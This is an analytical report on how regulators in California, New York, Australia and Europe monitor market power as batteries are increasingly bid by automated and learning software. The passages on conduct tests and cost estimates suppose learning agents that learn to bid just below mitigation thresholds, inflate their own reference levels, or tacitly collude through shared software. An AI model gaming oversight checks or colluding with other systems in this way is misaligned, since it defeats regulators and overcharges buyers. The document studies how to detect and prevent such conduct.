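Mitigation has had little effect on California's batteries so far. In 2024, it increased their output, or reduced their charging, by at most about 40 MW on average in the fifteen-minute market. This could mean that few battery operators tried to use local market power, or that the cost estimates used in mitigation were too high to restrain those that did.

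### The dispute over the estimate

An estimate that stays at $88 all day is likely to be too low in the afternoon and too high in the evening. At 4 p.m., the owner may be waiting for a price of $150 at 7 p.m. By 8 p.m., few expensive hours remain, and unsold energy may be worth only the overnight price.

In July 2026, CAISO's *Storage Design and Modeling* (2026) set out its preferred reform, which would vary the estimate by time of day. It would also add a minimum based on the price of gas, so that the operator would not empty batteries before it used hydro plants. CAISO's own Department of Market Monitoring objected. Its *Comments on Storage Design and Modeling* (2026) argues that gas prices affect a battery only through electricity prices, which the formula already includes. The department proposed an alternative with no gas minimum and a lower estimate in the evening.

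For the battery in the example, the main parts of the three formulas give these estimates per megawatt-hour:

| Formula | Before the step down | After the step down |
|---|---|---|
| Current | $88 | $88 |
| CAISO's proposal | $157 | $112 |
| Market monitors' proposal | $123 | $70 |

The timing of the step matters as much as its size. Under CAISO's proposal, the estimate falls when the hour with the fourth-highest price arrives. In 2024 and 2025, that hour was most often 9 to 10 pm, and on such days the highest estimate would have applied throughout the evening peak.

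In *Supplemental Comments on Storage Design and Modeling* (2026), the monitors tested both proposals on data from those two years. Between 5 and 9 pm, CAISO's estimate averaged 74% above the real-time price. A battery owner with local market power could therefore have asked far more than the market price without having its bid cut.

Battery owners worry about the opposite error: a low estimate could lead the operator to empty a battery before the most expensive hours. The monitors checked whether a fully charged four-hour battery would still have energy in the 16 most expensive quarter-hours of the day. With their lower estimate, and with bids limited only when the operator actually found grounds to do so, the battery would have had energy in 99.6% of those quarter-hours. If the operator had limited its bids in every interval, the figure would still have been 91.6%. The monitors' formula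 looks better on this evidence, but congestion could become more frequent. A few empty batteries also matter more on a day when the grid is short of power.

### Conduct and impact tests

New York and New England also limit bids automatically, but they allow sellers a margin above cost. The operator compares each bid with a reference level, often based on the plant's accepted bids over the previous 90 days. A bid that exceeds this level by too much fails the conduct test. The operator then applies an impact test, which calculates how much the bid would raise the market price, and replaces the bid only if it fails both tests.

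New York's general conduct threshold is 300% or $100 above the reference level, whichever is lower. The impact threshold is a price rise of 200% or $100, whichever is lower. Suppose firm A, whose reference level is $40, offers 100 MW at $500. The offer fails the conduct test, which allows at most $140. But it raises the market price only from $60 to $150, which is $10 short of the impact threshold, so the operator does not lower the bid and buyers pay an extra $85,500. Tighter thresholds apply in congested areas.

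*Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets* (Fusar Bassini, Adelowo and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' 2019 bids in the two markets when conditions were just above and just below the thresholds at which congestion or a pivotal supplier activates the price limits. About 30–40% of the bidders studied lowered their highest bids by $4 to $10 per megawatt-hour when the limits applied. The market-wide effect was too small to detect, which suggests that the thresholds are too generous. In a simulation, stricter thresholds saved buyers $350,000 to $980,000 in each affected hour, with fewer than 33 such hours a year.

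A learning agent could respond in the same way without knowing the rules. If it earned less whenever its bid crossed the threshold, it would learn to bid just below the threshold. Reference levels based on past bids are also vulnerable, because an agent that raised its offers a few dollars at a time, and still sold its output, would raise the level against which the operator judged it.

### How Australia's regulator reviews bids

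The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) measures how often a company is pivotal, meaning that the market could not have met demand without it, counting possible imports as supply. According to the AER, Stanwell was pivotal in Queensland 11% of the time in 2024–25, down from 27% two years earlier. The results vary widely within the day. Queensland's largest supplier was pivotal 70% of the time at 6:30 pm and 1% at noon.

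The AER then compares companies' offers with surplus capacity (available capacity, including possible imports, minus demand) and residual demand after wind and solar, the same two measures it used to sort intervals for the New South Wales batteries. The four-seller market has 250 MW of surplus capacity and 650 MW of residual demand. The AER divides each measure into ten bands based on the past five years, which gives a grid of 100 combinations from abundant supply to extreme scarcity.

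For coal and gas plants, the AER calculates how much capacity the owner offered well above cost in each combination. The threshold is estimated running cost plus $50 per megawatt-hour for coal, and plus 25% for gas. If firm A owned a coal plant with a running cost of $40 per megawatt-hour, any capacity it offered above $90 would count as marked up.

High markups are common even when they cannot affect the price. In New South Wales, gas plants marked up 99% of their capacity in the most abundant conditions of 2025, when they had little reason to run. In the tightest conditions, the marked-up share was 47% in New South Wales, 35% in South Australia and 59% in Victoria. The AER suggests that some owners price part of their capacity high to save fuel or to avoid starting a plant for a brief price spike. It therefore uses the measure to decide which conduct to examine more closely.

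A company's hedge contracts can show whether it had a motive to withhold. In 2025, the AER used a new power to compel companies to report exchange-traded contracts, privately agreed contracts and long-term purchases from wind and solar farms. With such data, an investigator could check whether firm A had hedged more than 278 MW, the level above which withholding would cost it money.

The record is still missing one side of some trades because banks and trading firms do not have to report. Companies can also buy rights to the money that AEMO, the market operator, collects when prices differ between regions. A company that holds these rights may gain from a price gap even if its own plants do not. In its 2026 report, the AER used the contract data mainly to describe the contract market, and it plans to examine links between contracts and bidding more closely.

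### How European regulators screen trading data

European regulators have an unusually detailed record of orders. Under REMIT, companies must report their orders and trades on organised markets to ACER, generally by the next working day. They must also disclose outages and other inside information that could move prices.

ACER runs automated screens over the trading data to find suspicious patterns, such as large orders that a trader withdraws before anyone can accept them. Its analysts review the results before alerting a national regulator. Exchanges also monitor their own markets and must report a suspected breach within four weeks of becoming aware of it.

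These screens are better suited to detecting false signals than withholding. If an owner never offers a plant, there is no order to examine. In Germany and many other countries, a company can also combine its plants into one portfolio bid, so a regulator cannot tell from an expensive order which plant is behind it. To find withholding, the regulator has to combine orders with data on outages, output and fuel costs, and it faces the same uncertainty as the researchers who studied Germany's idle plants.

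Some national authorities also test for pivotal suppliers. Germany's competition authority presumes that a producer is dominant if the market cannot meet demand without it in at least 5% of the year's hours. By that standard, Stanwell would have been presumed dominant in Queensland in 2024–25, although Germany and Australia do the calculation differently.

### When costs change within minutes

Bidding software can revalue a battery's stored energy every five minutes, while CAISO estimates that value once a day. If new wind forecasts cut the value from $200 to $90 at half past five, the software can lower its bid at once, but CAISO's estimate stays the same. A learning agent could also learn in which hours the estimate is furthest above the true value, and raise its bids then.

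CAISO considered calculating a separate estimate for each hour in real time but found this the most complex option because it would need new data and systems. Some companies proposed exempting batteries from mitigation, but a clear majority of those that commented preferred a better estimate.

The AER avoids errors in cost estimates by comparing batteries' offers with the market price, but batteries can raise that price themselves. If several hold back capacity together and raise the price from $100 to $300, a battery offering at $250 counts as willing to run, even if its energy is worth only $80.

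### Too many rebids and no emails

Australia had 73 million rebids in 2025, or about 200,000 a day. Computers can easily count and sort them, but judging the reasons for them is harder. A company has to rebid as soon as practicable after conditions change and give a brief, specific and verifiable reason. Software that tracks the operator's forecast can truthfully cite a new forecast as its reason almost every five minutes, whatever its strategy.

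The AER has therefore suggested that companies also record the trigger for each automated rebid, the threshold the program applied and any standing instructions to the software provider. A learning agent may have no such threshold.

Monitors can manage the volume by concentrating on extreme prices, as the AER does in its reports on prices above $5,000. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it can miss software that raises prices slightly on many ordinary evenings. The extra battery sales that Eschenbaum simulated would have lowered prices by $2.70 per megawatt-hour on average, far too little to trigger such a report.

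If a learning agent developed the strategy, investigators may find no phone calls or internal messages like those in the Reliant and JPMorgan cases. This matters less for tests that don't depend on intent, such as California's. The AER also treats bids that keep the cheapest plants from running as a source of inefficiency, whatever their purpose. The lack of messages becomes a problem when a regulator finds a suspicious pattern and wants to bring a case that requires proof of intent or agreement.

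### Different causes, similar prices

A high price can have several causes, and the standard measures can distinguish only some of them. The table shows two of these measures for versions of the four-seller market. In the last three rows, firm D has joined the market with 300 MW at B's cost of $60, and both firms ask $140.

| Cause of the high price | Price | Index without firm A | Capacity offered far above cost |
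|---|---|---|---|
| Demand rises to 1,010 MW | $150 | 0.79 | None |
| A prices 100 MW at $500 | $150 | 0.84 | 100 MW |
| B and D collude | $140 | 1.16 | 600 MW |
| B's and D's programs stopped exploring too soon | $140 | 1.16 | 600 MW |
| A software error inflates B's and D's offers | $140 | 1.16 | 600 MW |

The measures distinguish scarcity from markups if the monitor knows the sellers' costs. They also show that A could raise the price on its own in the first two cases but not in the others. But they do not distinguish between collusion, poor learning and a software error.

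The difference affects what a regulator should do. An owner can correct an error once someone points it out. A program that explored too little may start undercutting if it tries more bids, but programs that punish price cuts would return to the high price. The Danish researchers separated such cases by running tests on their simulated programs, which a monitor that sees only bids and prices cannot repeat.

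### Many owners, one program

Pivotal-supplier tests treat separate companies as separate sellers. With firm D in the market, neither B nor D is pivotal, because removing either firm leaves 1,200 MW to meet 950 MW of demand. Removing both leaves only 900 MW, which gives an index of 0.95. If one program bid for B and D to maximise their joint profit, it would have a pivotal supplier's power over the price, but a test that removed one owner at a time would not detect that power.

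California's test is less vulnerable because it removes three companies at once, but a software provider may have many more than three customers. Suppose ten companies each own a 20 MW battery in the city, which needs 100 MW from them. Removing any three leaves 140 MW, so the line passes with an index of 1.4. If one provider bids for eight of the batteries, only 40 MW are outside its control, which gives an index of 0.4.

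The same problem affects measures of concentration. The AER assigns each plant's output to the company that owns the rights to it and treats a region as highly concentrated when the Herfindahl–Hirschman index exceeds 2,000. It recognises the risk that a shared program could treat its customers' capacity as a single block, but its published measures do not show how much capacity each software provider handles.

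Counting by provider would overstate market power if the program bid for each owner separately. The eight batteries in the city would then compete with one another, and the index of 0.4 would lead the operator to lower bids without good reason. To choose between the two counts, a monitor needs to know who writes each battery's bids and whose profit the program maximises, and it cannot learn either from the bids.

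## Proposals for monitoring learning agents

Much of Australia's debate about monitoring bidding software goes back to one study by AEMC staff. WattClarity's *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper 'Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion'* (2025) reports that they wrote it in July 2024, but the commission didn't publish it until September 2025. Proposals since then range from a two-letter label on bids to changes in competition law.

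### Three unattractive choices

AEMC staff consider the National Electricity Market (NEM) prone to collusion because every seller's electricity is identical, buyers barely respond to price, and the same companies repeatedly bid against each other. New plants can take more than three years to plan and connect, and the ten largest generating companies produced nearly 80% of the electricity in 2023. The staff also say that five-minute settlement raised the number of times these companies interact from 48 to 288 a day. That overstates the change, because the operator already held an auction every five minutes and averaged the prices over each half hour.

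Sellers can also see a lot of what their rivals are doing. AEMO publishes detailed data on network limits, and software companies use it to estimate how much each rival will produce for the rest of the day. For a fee, a seller can run an offline copy of AEMO's dispatch program to see how a different bid would change the price.

The staff's main worry is that several generators each move a small part of their cheap capacity, 10% in the staff's illustration, to a higher price band. If wind, A and B in the four-seller market each withhold 10%, they offer 900 MW in total, C has to run, and the price rises from $60 to $150. The staff call this low-risk because a seller loses little if another stops withholding. If A returns its 40 MW, the 60 MW still withheld by the other two keeps the price at $150. Neither of them would then gain by returning its own 30 MW, because the price would fall to $60.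 The high price could therefore last without any threat of retaliation, and a regulator would struggle to call it collusion.

AEMC staff see drawbacks in all three responses they considered. If regulators wait for collusion to appear, buyers will pay for it before regulators act. Detecting collusion may be too expensive or even impossible. Banning pricing algorithms would also remove their benefits, such as letting small owners trade without a team of traders. The staff recommended that AEMC set up a working group with the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) and the competition regulator, the ACCC.

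### What regulators have done since

The government-commissioned review chaired by Tim Nelson took up the concern in its draft report of August 2025. According to Tesla (2026), the review called in that draft for responses to the risks "created by excessive rebidding and algorithmic bidding". It later used milder wording, calling for "a broader understanding of the risks and opportunities" before any rule change, according to AFMA's *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026). AFMA represents companies that trade in Australia's financial markets, including electricity traders. According to WattClarity's *Final Nelson Review report and ministerial communique released* (2025), the final report came out on 16 December 2025 and energy ministers agreed in principle to its core recommendations. The ministers asked AEMC to lead the work on algorithms.

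In March 2026, the Australian Energy Regulator proposed its label for automated rebids and asked for views on a duty to certify, test and keep records of every bidding model. The Australian Financial Markets Association said it was premature to cover bidding software in the guideline before the Australian Energy Market Commission had finished its work.

The AER then postponed the guideline for an unrelated reason. It explained that the guideline also has to cover a new scheme that lets household batteries and other small resources bid in the auction, and that AEMO had proposed to pause that scheme. The August 2026 bulletin kept the advice on oversight and records but omitted the label and the certification duty.

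### Who writes the bids

The label would have been easy to add. Each rebid already carries a category code, such as P for a change at the plant or A for a new AEMO forecast, and the code for an automated rebid would have become P-AB or A-AB. A monitor could then have compared bids written by software with bids written by people.

Fluence expects that many companies would put AB on everything, because a trader often changes a setting and the program then writes the rebid. It adds that the AER can already ask for the records behind any bid. A more basic weakness is that the label would not name the software, so it would not show whether two batteries marked AB use the same program or rival ones.

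A register of providers would fill that gap, and researchers would no longer have to infer the links from public sources, as Eschenbaum did. If the register also recorded when an owner changed provider, researchers could compare the same battery's bids before and after the switch. Tesla supports recording in a battery's registration which company bids for it or influences its bids, but it is unclear whether Tesla means to include software providers.

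### Counting batteries by provider

With a register, a monitor could test for market power by provider as well as by owner. Suppose three 100 MW batteries with different owners replace firm B in the four-seller market, and their stored energy is also worth $60 per megawatt-hour. Demand is still 950 MW.

| Seller removed | Remaining supply (MW) | Residual supply index | Highest price it could obtain |
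|---|---|---|---|
| One battery | 1,100 | 1.16 | Just under $150 |
| All three, as one block | 900 | 0.95 | The price cap |

A single battery is not pivotal, but it still has some power over the price. The other two batteries leave 50 MW of demand uncovered, so the third could offer at $149 and sell 50 MW. If it offered above $150, C would replace it.

C cannot replace all three, so if one program bids for them as a block, buyers need 50 MW from that block whatever the price. If the price reached Australia's cap of $23,200 per MWh, buyers would pay about $22 million for the hour instead of $57,000.

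Eschenbaum found a threshold of about 30% in the conduct test, which is the main evidence that provider shares matter. Batteries owned by other companies accounted for 83% of the effect on rivals' profits that the test attributes to shared software, and a count by owner would treat those batteries as competitors.

But the 30% figure comes from one study of four regions, and a provider's share near the market price changes from one auction to the next. Providers can also lose customers faster than generators lose power stations. Declan Kelly, writing in WattClarity, notes that barriers to entry in software are fairly low and newer companies such as Optigrid already compete with Tesla and Fluence. Because a program may also bid for each owner separately, a high provider share is a good reason to inspect the software, but not to cut its customers' bids.

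### Clearing the auction again

A regulator could repeat Eschenbaum's conduct test, which clears the auction again with one battery's bid changed, and include the hedge contracts and other plants that Eschenbaum left out. According to HSF Kramer, the AER now receives contract data, with the first reports due on 31 March 2026. The AER could calculate whether a missed sale protected the owner's own coal plant or a rival's battery, and could ask owners about warranty limits, which outsiders have to guess.

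A monitor could cope with the number of bids by sampling auctions and starting with the largest price effects. AEMC staff worried about the cost of analysing more than a million bids a month, and there are now several times as many. But Eschenbaum needed only a sample of auctions, and the price effects were very uneven. One in ten of the most profitable changes would have lowered the price by more than $6, and the largest reduction would have been about $59.

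The method would still depend on an estimate of the value of stored energy. It is suitable for a regulator deciding where to ask questions, but a court would want more evidence.

### Testing software before use

The AER's certification idea would require companies to test a model before using it and recertify it after material changes. The test could follow the Danish simulation. A tester would run several copies of the model against each other, force one to cut its price, and watch how the others responded.

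AEMC staff cite work by Courthoud showing that a bidding program's inputs may not reveal whether it can learn to collude. Another detection method requires retraining the program from scratch, but Courthoud objects that regulators cannot ask companies to reset software they are using. Testing a copy of the program avoids that problem.

Passing the test would be limited evidence of how the program will behave in the market, because its behaviour depends on its simulated rivals, which may bid differently from the real ones. A learning agent also keeps changing after the test, and if it updates itself every night, it is hard to say which update is a material change. Testing during training may be more useful, since that is when intervention worked in Abada and Lambin's simulation.

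Checking whose profit a program maximises is a narrower task than simulating the whole market, and it would cost far less. Tesla says it would welcome outside verification that bidding algorithms act independently for different companies. For software that forecasts prices and then calculates the best bid, an auditor could read the objective in the code. The auditor should also check how the program estimates a battery's effect on price, because an error there could have the same effect as a joint objective. This inspection could answer the main question that Eschenbaum's study leaves open.

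### How much rivals should know

AEMC staff want market participants to receive only the information they need to bid efficiently. They would avoid publishing anything that reveals a competitor's pricing strategy or its ability to store or generate electricity. As examples, they mention delaying the publication of past bids and publishing only the network limits that currently bind. They cite Byrne and de Roos, who studied petrol stations in Perth and found that tacit collusion raised margins by up to 57% between 2010 and 2015. Public data, including every station's price for the next day, had helped the stations coordinate.

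Australia has since moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025, a year after the staff wrote their advice, AEMO began publishing how much energy batteries hold. According to GridBeyond's *Key reforms proposed in the 2025 NEM wholesale market review*, the draft of the Nelson review called for more transparency about storage levels, even though it also called for action on algorithmic bidding.

The two aims conflict. Suppose two of the three batteries in the example are empty. Wind, A and C can supply only 900 MW without the third battery, so it is pivotal. If its owner knows the others are empty, it has good reason to save its energy for the hour when the grid is shortest of power, which helps buyers. But the owner also knows it can then bid at the price cap. If several batteries still hold energy and use the same software, they will all raise their bids together in response to the same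 figures. Eschenbaum found both effects after the 2025 reform and describes them as two sides of one channel.

Delaying the publication of individual bids and energy levels would reduce both its risks and its benefits. A storage owner who learns tomorrow that its rivals were empty tonight cannot use that fact to raise tonight's price or to save energy for the hour when it is most needed. A delay would also do little to stop patient sellers from retaliating. Permanent secrecy would be worse, because outside researchers would lose the bids they use to detect market power. Publishing the data after a longer delay would preserve that evidence.

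### Duties to prevent and explain

In a 2021 article on algorithmic collusion, Chan proposed two changes to Australian competition law. Generators that use AI would have to tell the ACCC when their algorithms change. The ban on concerted practices would also cover a company if economic analysis showed collusive conduct and the company was aware of it but took "no reasonable steps to prevent the conduct".

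The second change would cover firms B and D if their programs had separately learned to ask $140. A regulator could make both owners aware by sending them its analysis. Defining a reasonable step would be harder. An owner could retrain the program or change provider, but if the price stayed high, a court would have to decide what price was low enough.

Bids may also be hard to explain. AFMA members complain that the reasons some bidding programs generate lack the detail to show a bid's purpose. AEMC staff cite the OECD's warning that nobody may be able to explain a decision that a learning system made without instructions. A strict duty to explain every bid could therefore keep learning agents out of the market. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) supports more monitoring of AI bidding but calls for the AER to show that it can enforce any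 special duties in practice.

AFMA suggests borrowing from financial markets, where clients can send orders to an exchange through a broker's computer system. The broker is responsible for every order and must have adequate controls, whether or not the system uses AI. AFMA opposes making software providers liable as well. It says such provisions typically catch "getaway drivers, not car manufacturers", and that vendors might stop offering their products in Australia. The comparison suits a provider that sells a tool and has no further involvement, but it is less apt for one that keeps updating the software for several rivals and is the only party that can see all their results.

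Checking staff rosters would be an easy way to test whether companies meet their existing duty to always have staff available to respond to AEMO's instructions. AEMC staff heard that some bidding teams leave the software unattended overnight, but Fluence told the AER that every unit's trading team has at least one person on shift around the clock.

### More contracts, more owners and home batteries

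AEMC staff think that the most effective policies are those that make the market more competitive, whoever or whatever writes the bids.

Hedge contracts reduce a seller's gain from a high price. The Nelson review proposed a market-making obligation, under which some companies must offer standard contracts so that others can always trade them. The final report changed this from a constant duty to one that applies when certain triggers are met, according to Mallesons' *NEM Review final report released*. Modo Energy (2026) reports that a working group started in May 2026 and has 18 months to design the contracts. The contracts will therefore have little effect before late 2027. Making contracts easier to trade does not oblige a battery owner to sell them, and a battery that runs for two hours cannot back a contract for the whole day.

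New owners are already entering the market. According to Tesla, the established companies that both generate and retail electricity owned only 2 of the 16 winning projects in one recent government tender for storage and other flexible plants, or 0.5 of 4.13 gigawatts. But RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* reports that these companies own or control many of the new big batteries. Both can be true, because an independent owner may sell control of its battery to one of them. Counting owners may also overstate competition if the new owners choose the same software provider.

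Flexible demand can also make withholding unprofitable. In the four-seller example, slightly more than 50 MW would stop firm A from withholding. About 11,000 home batteries of 5 kW each could supply that if they started discharging as soon as the price rose above $60.

This remedy depends on who controls the home batteries, because even millions of them would be a weaker check on market power if two or three companies ran them all. In the conference version of Abada and Lambin's simulation, a few companies ran fleets of household batteries, and the programs reached high profits even though their task was to maximise the households' gains. AEMO's proposed pause would delay home batteries' full entry into the auction, though they can still reduce demand without bidding.

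### The sceptics' case

Kelly, Tesla and Fluence think regulators are worrying about the wrong thing. Tesla argues that the concern behind recent criticism is concentrated ownership of flexible plants, which lets established companies use any tool to keep their influence. Batteries compete with gas plants to supply the evening peak, and Tesla says battery ownership is much less concentrated. Kelly thinks tacit collusion may be impossible in the NEM, given its complexity and number of participants, and warns that rules on software would slow the entry of batteries, which are reducing the existing concentration.

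Considerable evidence supports them. Sellers in California withheld supply on a large scale when people wrote the bids, and South Australia's prices hit the cap in June 2026 mostly because of a lack of stored energy. The cost Eschenbaum attributes to shared software is small.

But separate ownership does not rule out market power if the owners hand their bids to one program. The sceptics also rely partly on providers' descriptions of their own products, which cover only today's software. Their argument works well against banning or slowing automated bidding, but not against a register or an audit, which would hardly discourage anyone from building a battery. Kelly also thinks that regulators should first learn much more about how companies use algorithms, and they can't do that without knowing who writes the bids.

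### Limiting bids beforehand or reviewing them afterwards

Automatic mitigation works equally well on learning agents and human traders, so a market that already uses it, such as California's, would gain most from a provider register and better estimates of the value of stored energy. If an audit had shown that a bidding program pursued the joint profit of the batteries using it, the operator could remove all of them from the supply counted in its market power test. The operator has little need for a label on each bid or for the seller's reasons.

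Adopting mitigation in Australia would have serious drawbacks. AEMO would have to estimate the value of every battery's energy before each five-minute auction. Generators in the NEM also rely on occasional very high prices to pay for their plants, because the Nelson review kept a market that pays only for energy. If the operator lowered bids that reflected real scarcity, fewer companies would build plants. In its *Wholesale electricity markets performance report* (2026), the AER already expects narrower price spreads to affect investment.

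Logs, contract data and repeated clearing are more useful to a regulator that reviews bids afterwards, because it has time to examine them and must show why a seller bid as it did. A duty to act on a warning also suits a market with this kind of review. Testing agents before use matters more there, since the regulator cannot stop a high price as it happens.

Europe could use some of these tools more easily than others. The reports on algorithms that companies must file from October 2027 could serve as a register if regulators can tell when two companies use the same product. Repeating the auction with altered bids would be harder where companies submit one bid for a whole portfolio, and continuous intraday trading has no auction to repeat.
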